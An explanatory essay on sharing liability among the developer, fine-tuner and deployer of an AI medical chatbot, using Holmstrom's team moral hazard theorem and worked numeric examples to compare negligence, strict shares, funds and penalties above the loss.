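# No-fault collective liability and safety effort in AI supply chains

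## The firms in an AI supply chain and the ways they can share liability

Under no-fault collective liability, several firms share the cost of a harm, and nobody has to prove that any of them was careless. Older industries already have versions of it. In the United States, a tax on every vaccine dose feeds a fund for people with vaccine injuries, and nuclear plant operators pay into a common pool. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests both as possible models for AI, because an AI product usually passes through several firms and the people it harms may be unable to tell which one was at fault.

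Liability compensates victims and gives firms a financial reason to prevent accidents. Sharing liability among firms helps with compensation, but its effect on prevention is harder to predict. A firm that bears only part of a loss may leave prevention to others (economists call this free riding), but a firm that now pays nothing would have to pay something, which would give it a reason to prevent accidents. Which effect is larger depends on details that the terms "no-fault" and "collective" don't specify, and on what law the shared scheme replaces.

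### One chatbot, three firms

Three firms might be involved in making a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A developer trains the underlying language model. A fine-tuner, such as a medical software company, trains it further on clinical material. A deployer, such as a pharmacy chain, puts the chatbot on its website, writes the standing instructions for every conversation, and decides who may use it. Researchers call such a network an AI supply chain, with the developer upstream and the deployer downstream.

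In practice, these roles are less distinct. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that one company can hold different roles in different relationships, and other contributors supply data or computing. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app for summarising doctors' visits whose maker fine-tunes another organisation's model on datasets from two unrelated hospitals. Fine-tuning can also be joint work. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer often supplies the computing as well as the base model, while the downstream firm supplies data and expertise.

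All three firms can put in safety effort, meaning costly work that lowers the chance or size of harm. The developer can choose its training data carefully, train the model to express uncertainty, test it for known failures and publish the results. Some protections are more practical at this stage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that changing the model prevents prohibited content more reliably than overlapping safeguards at every firm downstream. The fine-tuner can vet its clinical data and check whether the new training has damaged the model. The deployer can keep the chatbot off risky subjects, send urgent cases to a pharmacist, read the chatbot's logs and switch it off.

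Training a model for medicine does not reliably make it safer. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, put 200 real patient questions to three general models and three medical ones, and had other AI models grade the answers for risky language from 0 to 5. The models' average scores were close, from 1.24 to 1.43, but the kind of risk differed. Two of the medical models scored lower than their general counterparts on mentions of high-alert drugs, where an error does serious damage, and higher on overconfident assertions. The models in one of those pairs had different base architectures, so part of the difference may not come from medical training. A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), found about what chance would produce, with 7 of 14 medical models committing fewer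 safety violations than their general counterparts.

The deployer's choices can do harm on their own. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 1,500 medical chatbots on the web and flagged 49.8% of them for misuse, based on their names, descriptions and suggested opening questions. The deployer chooses all of these, whichever model the chatbot uses.

### What each firm can see, and what a victim can prove

Knowledge of the risks is spread along the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers know the weaknesses of their models but not what other firms will do with them. The firms that adapt a model shape it for the setting in which harm happens, but they are often smaller and less skilled. The firm that uses the system understands that use best, but may never hear of a failure that someone upstream has already found. Commercial secrecy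 explains some of these gaps. In other cases the upstream firm does not know that it has created a risk, or the risk comes from combining two components and appears only in use.

The pharmacy chain can question its chatbot at length and still know little about the data behind the answers. If the developer updates the base model, the chatbot may behave differently, and Hopkins, Cen and colleagues note that a downstream firm may be unable to reverse the change. Older, single-purpose systems posed less of a problem because developer and deployer often built them together, and both could foresee the likely harms. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer's work is much further removed from the eventual injury with a general-purpose model than with a single-purpose one.

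A victim sees less of the supply chain than any of the firms do. If a bolt fails in a car, an engineer can take the car apart and find out who made it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues liken AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because nobody can easily separate what each contributor put in when given only the finished model. Hilbert considers a case very close to the pharmacy's, in which a chatbot offered as a health service answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. Early design decisions, the model's tendency to make things up and the choice to use it in a high-risk setting all contribute to the harm, but none of them comes down to a particular setting that a lawyer could point to in court. Even to trace the harm to these causes, the patient needs experts who can audit the system from outside and, ideally, access to software that the firms keep secret. Beatriz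 Botero Arcila, a law professor quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), adds that an AI accident often results from several mistakes, so there may be no single cause to find.

When an AI system causes harm, the deployer can blame a change in the base model, while the developer can blame the way the deployer built the model into a product. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call the result a "nobody's fault" environment and observe that large model providers can also impose contract terms that disclaim responsibility. In Britain, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights finds in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to spot or prevent harm.

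Courts divide a loss among its causes where they can. The older American rule, reproduced on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, divides the loss when the harms are distinct or when there is "a reasonable basis" for measuring each cause's contribution to a single harm. With a stroke and a blended model, there may be no such basis, and the law then needs another way to decide who pays.

### One accident under each rule

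Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks her pharmacy's chatbot whether she can stop taking it for a while. The chatbot says she can and expresses no doubt. She stops and has a stroke. (Doshi cites research in which clotting events rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years when patients interrupted such drugs on their own.) Her loss is $90,000. Suppose also that the fine-tuner skipped a test that a careful firm would have run, and that the developer and the deployer took all the care the law required.

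Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less than the required care. The fine-tuner owes the patient 90 and the other firms owe nothing. But the patient has to prove that the fine-tuner was careless and that its carelessness caused her stroke. If she can't, she bears the loss of 90 herself. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. If a legislature placed strict liability on the deployer alone, the pharmacy chain would pay 90 even though it had done everything reasonable to avoid the accident.

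Negligence and strict liability determine whether a firm is liable. When several firms are liable, a further rule is needed to divide the debt among them. Under several liability, each firm owes the victim only its own share, so three strictly liable firms with equal shares of the patient's loss of 90 owe her 30 each. Under joint and several liability, she may collect all 90 from any one of them. A firm that pays more than its share has a right of contribution, which lets it recover the excess from the others. If the patient collects from the developer because it is rich and easy to find, the developer can recover 30 from the fine-tuner and 30 from the deployer. Each firm then bears 30, as it would under several liability.

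The difference matters when a firm cannot pay. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt, several liability leaves the patient 30 short. Under joint and several liability, the developer and the deployer must cover the missing 30, and each pays 45 in total if the law divides it evenly between them.

Equal shares are a simplification, but they have a legal precedent. Under a model American statute, a *pro rata* share is an equal share, so three defendants would bear one third each, according to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, which also warns that the meanings of "joint" and "several" vary between places and sometimes contradict each other. Other laws set the shares by degree of fault. The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarise US case law for judges, lists five regimes for cases where several wrongdoers cause one indivisible harm, including hybrids of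 several liability and joint and several liability. In Texas's hybrid, a defendant pays only its percentage unless it is at least 50% responsible, according to *Joint and Several Liability* by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. Nevada and Oregon mostly use several liability in negligence cases but keep joint and several liability for some environmental harms, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes a similar exception for generative AI. That proposal is collective but still depends on fault, because it covers only negligent deployers and users.

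Lawyers call liability for defective products strict, but the victim still has a good deal to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, the patient need not show that anyone was careless, but she must show a defect, her damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Every language model gives some wrong answers, so the firms can argue that one bad answer among many thousands does not make the chatbot defective. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. The firms may then rebut the presumption.

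Hilbert also favours a presumption of this sort, which a company could defeat by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Deciding whether the company had shown this would look a lot like deciding whether it was at fault. A rule that made the firms share every loss their chatbot caused, whether or not the chatbot was defective, would cover losses that product liability leaves with the victim.

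### Four arrangements under one name

People who recommend no-fault collective liability for AI may mean any of at least four arrangements, which treat a careless firm very differently. Hilbert's list of shared models groups the vaccine tax and the nuclear pool with the Superfund law, under which the parties that contributed to a polluted site are liable for its cleanup.

With strict several shares, each firm in the chain owes the victim a set part of the loss. Strict joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one firm, and the firms then divide it among themselves. Under both rules, the victim has a direct legal claim against the firms, and the accident costs the firms money.

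The other two arrangements place a fund between the firms and the victims. They are no-fault schemes in the usual sense, which compensate victims without proof of fault, often from a fund and often in place of lawsuits. If the fund is financed by a flat levy, such as a fixed charge per conversation or per sale, the fine-tuner pays the same whether or not it ran its test. The vaccine tax is a levy of this kind. A fund can instead use experience rating, which sets each firm's levy by its own record of harm, or recourse, the right to reclaim a payout from the party responsible. Under either of these, firms do pay for the accident, though perhaps late and perhaps only in part.

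The table shows what each firm pays for the patient's stroke, excluding the levies that firms owe to a fund regardless of the stroke.

| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Deployer | Loss left with the patient | The same, if the fine-tuner is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Negligence, with proof of carelessness | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Negligence, without proof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
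| Strict liability on the deployer alone | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict several shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Strict joint and several liability, after contribution | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund with a flat levy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund with experience rating | higher levy later | higher levy later | higher levy later | 0 | 0 |
| Fund with full recourse against the fine-tuner | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

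Safety effort also depends heavily on whether the fund replaces lawsuits or supplements them. If the patient can still sue, a careless fine-tuner risks being held liable even when the levy is flat. Hilbert presents pooled funds as a complement to fault-based liability. A fund that replaces lawsuits is a different proposal because it removes that risk, even if it pays the same 90.

Under all four arrangements, the patient no longer has to identify the firm whose work led to her stroke, but someone must still decide whether the chatbot's answer led to it. A fund can apply this requirement loosely. By Hilbert's account, roughly 60% of the American vaccine fund's awards are settlements, in which the government never decides whether the vaccine was to blame. But if a fund wants to reclaim money from the responsible party, it must answer the harder question of who that is, though it has more money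 to investigate than a stroke patient does and can wait longer for an answer.

### Raising or lowering safety effort, compared with what

A firm decides on its safety effort before it knows whether an accident will happen. The expected loss is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the chance of the stroke in a given year is 10%, the expected loss is 0.10 × 90, or 9. If the fine-tuner's missing test would cut that chance to 5%, the expected loss would fall from 9 to 4.5, so the test is worth 4.5 a year to everyone combined.

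The fine-tuner, though, considers its own bill. Its marginal liability is the amount by which its expected bill falls when it adds one unit of safety effort, which here means running the test. If the fine-tuner alone is strictly liable, its bill falls by the full 4.5. If three firms share strict liability equally, it falls by 1.5, and joint and several liability gives the same figure as long as every firm can pay. If a flat levy is the only charge, running the test does not reduce the bill, however large the levy is. If an experience-rated fund charged a fifth of its payouts back to the fine-tuner, the test would reduce the bill by 0.9.

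Equal strict shares raise the fine-tuner's incentive from 0 to 1.5 compared with no liability, but lower it from 4.5 to 1.5 compared with strict liability on the fine-tuner alone. A claim that shared liability "weakens incentives" is therefore meaningless without a stated alternative.

How negligence compares with an equal share depends largely on proof. If courts would count the skipped test as carelessness and patients could always prove it, the fine-tuner would expect to pay 9 without the test and 0 with it, a far stronger incentive to test than an equal share gives. If patients won only one such case in ten, the fine-tuner would expect to pay 0.9 without the test, and the equal share would give the stronger incentive. On these numbers, the two rules give equal incentives when patients win one case in six. Nobody knows the real figure for AI accidents, but the difficulties of proof along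 the chain give some reason to expect a low one. If courts did not regard the test as part of required care, negligence would give the fine-tuner no reason to run it.

The law that a shared scheme would displace varies by place. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, expects existing contract and tort principles to govern most AI harms, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports. For a patient with no contract, that will often mean negligence. In the European Union, the relevant law is liability for defective products. For medical advice from a chatbot, there may be almost no liability to displace. Malpractice law determines who is liable for a clinician's harmful advice, but *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) finds no equivalent for a chatbot's. Reformers also have alternatives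 to strict sharing. Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla proposes that the firms share liability where someone can demonstrate fault, with a lighter burden of proof for victims, and would keep stricter rules for certain cases.

Even when the two liability rules being compared are fixed, the effect of switching can differ from firm to firm. Suppose a country moves from strict liability on the deployer alone to equal strict shares, and each of the three firms has a precaution that would halve the 10% risk. The deployer's marginal liability drops from 4.5 to 1.5, while the developer's and the fine-tuner's rise from 0 to 1.5. Whether patients end up safer depends on which firm's precaution is cheap.

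## Why sharing a loss weakens each firm's reason to prevent it

Under equal strict shares, the fine-tuner would gain only 1.5 of the 4.5 a year that its missing test is worth. A theorem about teams shows that no division of the loss can give all three firms the full 4.5 if the payments depend only on what happened and add up exactly to the loss.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers a group of people who earn money together. Each member chooses how hard to work and bears the cost of that work. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on what the team earned. Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines it as the problem that arises when an action is costly to take and others observe it imperfectly. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger,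 Martimort and Roux, 2024) gives movers as an example, since it is hard to separate what each member of a crew contributed.

A sharing rule sets each member's pay for every amount the team might earn. It has budget balance if the payments always add up exactly to those earnings. Effort is efficient when it maximises the team's earnings minus the members' total cost of working. Effort is in equilibrium when no member would gain by changing its own effort alone. Holmstrom proved that if efficiency requires work from two or more members, no sharing rule with budget balance can make efficient effort an equilibrium.

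Suppose a team has three members, and each unit of effort by any of them raises the team's earnings by $4. A member who puts in effort e bears a cost of e²/2 dollars, which rises at a rate of e dollars per unit. The team as a whole does best if each member continues until that rate reaches $4, at an effort of 4. But a member who receives a third of the earnings gains only $4/3 from an extra unit, and so stops at an effort of 4/3. To bring that member up to 4, the sharing rule would have to raise its pay by a full dollar for each extra dollar the team earned. The same is true of the other two members, so the team would have to pay out three extra dollars for every extra dollar it earned.

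The general proof has the same shape. Write x for the team's earnings, eᵢ for the effort of member i, cᵢ(eᵢ) for the cost of that effort and sᵢ(x) for the member's pay. Efficient effort satisfies

∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ),

while a member who maximises its own pay minus its own cost chooses

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ).

Both conditions can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member, so the slopes for n members must add up to n. Under budget balance the payments add up to x, so their slopes must also add up to 1. Both can be true only if the team has one member. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, gives the intuition that a member who slacks keeps the whole benefit of working less, while everyone shares the resulting loss.

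### Rules with jumps

In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, Border (2004) calls the argument from slopes a "fake proof". The argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with earnings, but a contract can instead make pay jump at a threshold. Suppose the team of three pays each member 16 if it earns the efficient total of 48, and nothing if it earns less. Efficient effort costs each member 8, so a member who works comes out 8 ahead, and one who slacks gets nothing. If the others work, each member will work too, even though nobody receives a full dollar for each extra dollar earned.

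This rule breaks budget balance, because a team that earned 47 would have to give the 47 away. The full proof shows that no rule with a jump can avoid this problem. Suppose one member cuts its effort from 4 to 3.9. The team's earnings fall by 0.4, to 47.6, and the member saves effort worth 0.395. To deter this, the member's pay must be at least 0.395 lower at 47.6 than at 48. But earnings are 47.6 whichever member slacked, so the rule must cut all three members' pay by at least 0.395 each, or 1.185 in total. The team has only 0.4 less to hand out. The argument compares pay at two levels of earnings, so it holds whether pay falls gradually between them or all at once.

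Iwata reaches the same conclusion by another route in *Team production and constant share*, and also shows that fixed percentages can bring about any level of effort that a complicated budget-balanced rule can. A rule can make one member's pay more sensitive to earnings only by making another's less so, and the total incentive stays the same. A legislature that tried to improve on fixed shares with a formula based only on the size of the harm would face the same limit, at least if it wanted every firm to do some safety work.

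### From a shared output to a shared loss

Holmstrom's reasoning about teams also applies to firms in a supply chain, except that the firms share a loss instead of earnings. The reduction in expected loss from taking care corresponds to the team's earnings. Budget balance here means that the firms' payments add up exactly to the victim's loss. Feess and Hege (2001), in *Safety Regulation and Monitor Liability*, call this condition "balancedness" and describe it as liability without punitive damages, which are payments above the harm done.

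*The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting* (Feess and Nell, 1998) applies the theorem to a chain of two parties. A company's manager prepares its accounts and an auditor checks them, and investors lose money only if the manager makes a false statement and the auditor misses it. If the manager misreports 10% of the time and the auditor misses 20% of false statements, the chance of a loss is 2%. An auditor that halved its miss rate would cut that chance to 1%, but if it owed half of the investors' loss, it would get only half of the expected saving. Feess and Nell conclude that any proportional split of strict liability leads to too little care, because each party takes only part of the loss into account. To get efficient care from strict liability alone, the law would have to make each party bear the whole loss.

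Accidents also involve luck, which Holmstrom's theorem in its simple form leaves out. A patient may have a stroke even if all three firms were careful. Luck makes the proof easier if the accident has only one possible size. Suppose the stroke costs 90, so the firms pay a total of 90 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. The differences between each firm's bill with the stroke and its bill without it must then add up to 90. Care lowers the probability of the stroke, and a firm's reward for care is that fall in probability multiplied by its own difference. For all three firms to take the whole loss into account, each difference would have to be 90, or 270 in total. Two firms could face a difference of 90 if the third received 90 whenever a patient had a stroke, but the third firm would then profit from strokes.

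### Three firms and one expected loss

The theorem doesn't show how much safety is lost or whether sharing is worse than the alternatives. A worked example can help answer both questions. The developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer each choose a level of safety effort e, at a cost of e²/2. The expected loss to patients, in thousands of dollars a year, is 100 − 4 × total effort. Each unit of effort therefore prevents $4,000 of expected harm a year, whichever firm makes it, and no firm's effort changes the value of another's (a later section drops that assumption).

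The best outcome minimises the sum of the expected loss and the cost of effort. Each firm should increase its effort until the next bit costs as much as the harm it prevents, which again happens at e = 4. Total effort is then 12, the expected loss falls to 52, and effort costs 3 × 8 = 24.

If the three firms share strict liability equally, each unit of effort lowers a firm's own bill by 4/3, so each firm chooses an effort of 4/3. Total effort is 4 and the expected loss is 84. If one firm is strictly liable for the whole loss, each unit of its effort saves it the full 4, so it chooses an effort of 4 and the other two make none. With no liability, or with a flat levy, none of the three makes any effort.

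| Rule | Effort by each firm | Total effort | Expected loss | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 52 | 24 | 76 |
| Equal strict shares | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 4 | 84 | 2.7 | 86.7 |
| Strict liability on one firm | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 84 | 8 | 92 |
| No liability, or a flat levy | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Sharing liability reduces expected harm by 16 compared with no liability. It keeps patients exactly as safe as strict liability on one firm does, at a third of the cost, because each firm does only its cheapest safety work. Free riding still causes a loss, since the firms would prevent another 32 of expected harm in the best outcome. Strict liability on one firm recovers none of that 32, because it gives that firm the full incentive to prevent harm but leaves the other two with none.

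Shared liability and single-firm liability produce the same total effort here partly because of the assumed cost curve. With a cost of e²/2, each firm's effort is proportional to its share, and the shares add up to one, so shares of 50%, 25% and 25% would also produce a total effort of 4. If the cost rose faster with effort, at e³/3, a single liable firm would stop at 2, while three firms with equal shares would do about 1.15 each, or 3.5 in total, so sharing would make patients safer. If the cost rose more slowly, at (2/3)e^1.5, one liable firm would do 16 units and three sharing firms only 5.3 in total. Budget balance fixes the sum of the firms' incentives, but how much effort a given incentive produces depends on the technology.

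Results from models of AI supply chains also depend on the assumed costs and returns of safety effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that weak safety rules for firms that adapt a general-purpose model can make AI less safe if the model's creator faces no such rules. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find this effect and attributes it to the earlier paper's stylised quadratic costs and omission of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, each extra item of safety data costs the same but reduces accidents by less than the one before. If each firm faced a separate risk of this kind, and accidents fell in inverse proportion to the data, a firm that owed a third of the loss would still collect 58% as much data as one that owed all of it, which would favour sharing. However, Tsoy's assumption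 concerns ordinary errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophic ones.

Some firms may also be able to prevent harm more cheaply than others. Suppose safety work costs the developer half as much as it costs the other firms. If the developer alone is strictly liable, it chooses an effort of 8 and the expected loss falls to 68. The expected loss is 78.7 under equal shares and 84 if the deployer alone is strictly liable. A legislature that knows which firm can prevent harm most cheaply can therefore protect patients better by making that firm solely liable, but if it picks the wrong firm, patients are less protected than if it had split the loss.

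*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws both halves of this point from the standard economic analysis of accident law, which holds that liability should rest with the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost, but that where several parties can reduce it, one that faces no liability will tend to invest too little. Unequal shares are a compromise between the two. In this version of the example, total cost is lowest, at 80.8, when the developer bears 60% of the liability and each of the others bears 20%. It is 82.2 with equal shares and 84 when the developer bears all of it. The gains from choosing the best split are modest, and a court or legislature would need to know the firms' costs to find it.

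### Longer chains

Each firm's share of the loss shrinks as more firms join the chain. With equal shares and the original costs, each firm in a chain of n makes an effort of 4/n, so total effort stays at 4 and the expected loss stays at 84 regardless of the number of firms. The best possible outcome keeps improving, though, because each new firm could do some cheap safety work.

| Firms in the chain | Share of each | Effort by each | Expected loss with equal shares | Expected loss in the best outcome | Extra total cost of sharing |
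|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 84 | 68 | 4 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.33 | 84 | 52 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.67 | 84 | 4 | 33.3 |

The last column compares total costs, including the cost of effort, and equals 8(n − 1)²/n. For long chains, it grows by nearly 8 with each added firm.

Matters are worse if some of the new firms can do nothing about the harm. If three such firms join the original three and all six pay equal shares, the three that can prevent harm each bear a sixth of it and choose an effort of 0.67. Total effort falls from 4 to 2, and the expected loss rises from 84 to 92. A rule that makes many parties liable, so that victims can be sure of finding someone to pay, can weaken prevention in this way. For AI systems that act by themselves, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts data providers, model providers, application developers,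 deployers, tool providers, human supervisors and the organisation that uses the system among the parties. Some of these will have little influence on a given accident.

Feess and Hege recount that about 200 companies made and sold diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, between 1941 and 1971. The drug caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it, and courts considered dividing liability by market share. If 200 companies shared the loss equally, each would bear 0.5% of it, so a company that paid for a test preventing $1 million of harm would reduce its own liability by $5,000. Market shares were not equal, so a large seller would have had a stronger incentive than this and a small seller a weaker one.

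Gaps in enforcement dilute liability further. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI deployers that bear only a fraction of the social cost of failures, because liability is weak or because harms are diffuse and slow to appear. They check their systems too little whenever that fraction is below one, and not at all as it approaches zero. This dilution multiplies with the effect of sharing. If only half of the patients who suffer harm receive compensation, each firm's share of the loss falls from a third to a sixth, and the expected loss in the three-firm example is 92. Under the same gap in enforcement, a single liable firm would reduce its effort from 4 to 2, which also leaves an expected loss of 92.

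### What the argument assumes

Four premises about liability and the firms carry most of the argument:

- What each firm pays depends on the harm that occurred, and not on the firm's effort.
- The payments add up to the victim's loss.
- Every firm can pay its share.
- The firms do not make contracts about safety effort or watch one another's work.

Holmstrom's result also depends on how firms treat risk. It assumes that each member cares only about its average pay, and Rasmusen shows that the result can fail when members dislike risk. His "scapegoat" contract punishes one randomly chosen member if the team earns too little, and divides the fine among the rest. His "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one random member. Both keep the budget balanced, and both can deter slacking if members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. In Rasmusen's model, however, low earnings prove that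 somebody slacked, so a team that works properly is never punished. An AI accident doesn't prove that any firm was careless, so careful firms would also risk punishment, and a large developer that can absorb or insure its losses may not fear it much.

Other exceptions arise when firms choose from a limited list of actions instead of adjusting their effort by degrees. Legros and Matthews (1993) find that many partnerships of this kind can reach full efficiency. Some precautions in an AI supply chain fit this description, such as a test that a firm either runs or skips. Even under equal shares, the fine-tuner will run a test that costs 1, but it will skip one that costs 3, although that test is worth more than it costs. Sharing puts at risk only the precautions that cost more than the firm's own saving (1.5 here) but less than the whole benefit (4.5). Nobody has measured how much AI safety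 work falls in such a range.

The assumption that firms make no contracts about safety fits strangers better than it fits suppliers and customers. Feess and Nell remark that it would be odd to expect such contracts among drivers in a motorway pile-up, but natural between a manager and an auditor. In their model, the manager promises the auditor a bonus for each false statement it catches. Combined with the right split of strict liability, the bonus gives both efficient incentives, with no payments above the loss. AI firms do have contracts with one another, but a contract does not guarantee this result. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests in safety before it bargains with its customers over access fees, and it may invest too little because the fees return only part of the value its safety work creates. Fleckinger and colleagues find that letting agents observe each other's work reduces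 moral hazard and widens the range of contracts they can make.

A firm without enough assets to pay its share of a large loss has less to gain from preventing it, even if the law assigns the right share. Holmstrom proposed giving up budget balance, the premise that payments must add up to the total being shared, by having an outsider administer payments that do not. For liability, the firms together would pay more than the victim lost.

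Lawmakers can also keep budget balance if courts have even imperfect evidence about effort. *Efficient Liability Rules for Multi-Party Accidents with Moral Hazard* shows that the circumstances of an accident can carry statistical information about who was careless, and that a court can improve incentives by using it to adjust shares that would otherwise be fixed. Feess and Hege construct a rule for when a court can verify each firm's effort but does not know what that effort cost.

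Suppose two firms check a system independently, and a harm of 100 occurs only if both miss the same fault. The court expects each firm to miss 10% of faults. If both perform as expected, each pays 50 when the harm occurs. If one firm instead misses 20%, the rule makes it pay 75 and the other firm 25. The careless firm's expected payment, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by what the firm pays, rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while the careful firm's stays at 0.5. The expected harm rises from 1 to 2, so the careless firm bears the entire increase. Under equal shares, each firm would have borne half of it.

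To apply this rule, a court has to estimate how often each firm's checks fail. Feess and Hege suggest using resources as a rough substitute, for example by comparing how often a firm carried out a safety check with how often the rules required it. A court could compare the tests the fine-tuner ran on the medical model with those it should have run, provided that the fine-tuner kept honest records and somebody had set a standard for testing.

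## Two ways to restore the incentive: a fault test and payments above the loss

A court that can judge how careful each firm was can apply a negligence rule, which is simpler than adjusting shares. This rule drops the premise that a firm's bill depends only on the harm. Another remedy keeps that premise but drops budget balance, so the firms together pay more than the victim lost. In theory, either remedy can bring all three AI firms up to the efficient effort of 4.

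### Negligence with several firms

*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) examines which of the rules courts use to divide damages among several wrongdoers lead to efficient behaviour. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) summarises the results with an example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If both firms can pay, the court sets the standard of care at the socially best level, and liability is joint and several, then the only equilibrium is for both firms to take due care.

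In the three-firm example, suppose a court sets the standard at an effort of 4. Firms that meet it pay nothing. Firms that fall short pay for the harm that due care would have prevented, which is the part of the expected loss above 52. If only the fine-tuner drops to an effort of 3, the expected loss rises by 4 and the fine-tuner owes all of it. Its effort costs 4.5, so it spends 8.5 in total, compared with 8 if it had met the standard.

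Even if all three firms were careless and split the bill, at least one would save money by meeting the standard. Suppose each chooses an effort of 4/3, as it would under equal strict shares. The expected loss is then 84, which is 32 above the careful level. Each firm owes 10.7 and spends 0.9 on effort, or 11.6 in total, and any of them could cut its costs to 8 by meeting the standard. Dividing the 32 differently would not keep all three careless. Together they spend 34.7, compared with 24 if all were careful, so at least one must be paying more than the 8 that due care would cost.

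Kornhauser and Revesz get essentially the same results if careless firms owe the whole loss, including harm that due care would not have prevented. The incentive to take care is then much stronger in the three-firm example, where a lone careless firm would pay at least 60 to avoid spending 8 on care.

Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the choice between several liability and joint and several liability can matter even if every firm can pay. In the landfill model, a lone careless firm under several liability pays only in proportion to its waste, and the victim cannot collect the rest from a firm that was careful. If the fine-tuner owed a fixed third of the extra harm, it could choose an effort of 4/3 and spend 4.4 in total, less than it would spend by being careful. If the court instead divides liability by degree of fault, the only careless firm owes the full amount because it has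 all of the fault.

Strict liability shared in proportion to each firm's waste does not lead to efficient behaviour if damage is convex, meaning that each added tonne does more damage than the last. Suppose two firms dump 5 tonnes each and the damage equals the square of the total tonnage. The damage is 100 and each firm pays 50. If one firm dumps a sixth tonne, the damage rises to 121, and that firm pays six elevenths of it, or 66. Its bill rises by 16 while the damage rises by 21, and the other firm pays the remaining 5. Both firms therefore dump too much. If every tonne did the same damage, each firm would pay exactly for its own waste. The AI firms' equal shares do not vary with their conduct, so they weaken incentives even without convex damage.

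A negligence rule restores the incentive, but when every firm takes due care, nobody is liable and patients bear the remaining expected loss of 52.

### Payments above the loss

If each of the three firms instead had to pay the full loss whenever harm occurred, each unit of effort would save a firm the full 4. Each would then choose an effort of 4 whatever the others did, and the court would not have to judge anyone's care. Together the firms would expect to pay 156 a year for an expected loss of 52. Patients could receive 52, and the other 104 would have to go to somebody else, such as the state.

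| Rule | Effort by each firm | Expected loss | Total paid by the firms | Loss left with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strict shares | 4/3 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Negligence, standard of 4 | 4 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Full loss charged to every firm | 4 | 52 | 156 | 0 |

Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, worked out a rule under which each party pays for the marginal damage it causes. In the landfill example, this can be measured as the total damage minus the damage that would occur without the firm's waste. Five tonnes from one firm alone would do damage of 25, and the other firm's five tonnes raise that to 100, so each firm pays 75. Together they pay 150 for damage of 100. If one firm dumped a sixth tonne, its bill would rise by 21, which is all of the extra damage. According to Kornhauser and Revesz, this rule leads to efficient care and efficient decisions about whether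 to take up the activity at all.

Holmstrom's remedy for teams was a group penalty, such as the all-or-nothing pay rule in Border's notes. The equivalent for the AI firms would be to fine each firm 9 if the year's loss exceeded 52. A firm that cut its effort from 4 to 3.9 would save 0.395 but be fined 9. The three fines would total 27, although the extra harm would be only 0.4.

The group penalty fails more easily than charging every firm the full loss. If two firms have stopped trying, the third will be fined even if it makes a reasonable effort, so it has no reason to try either. A negligence rule with the correct standard prevents this outcome, in which every firm is careless. The group penalty would also fall on careful firms in an unlucky year, and Rasmusen notes that it does not generally produce efficient effort when members dislike risk.

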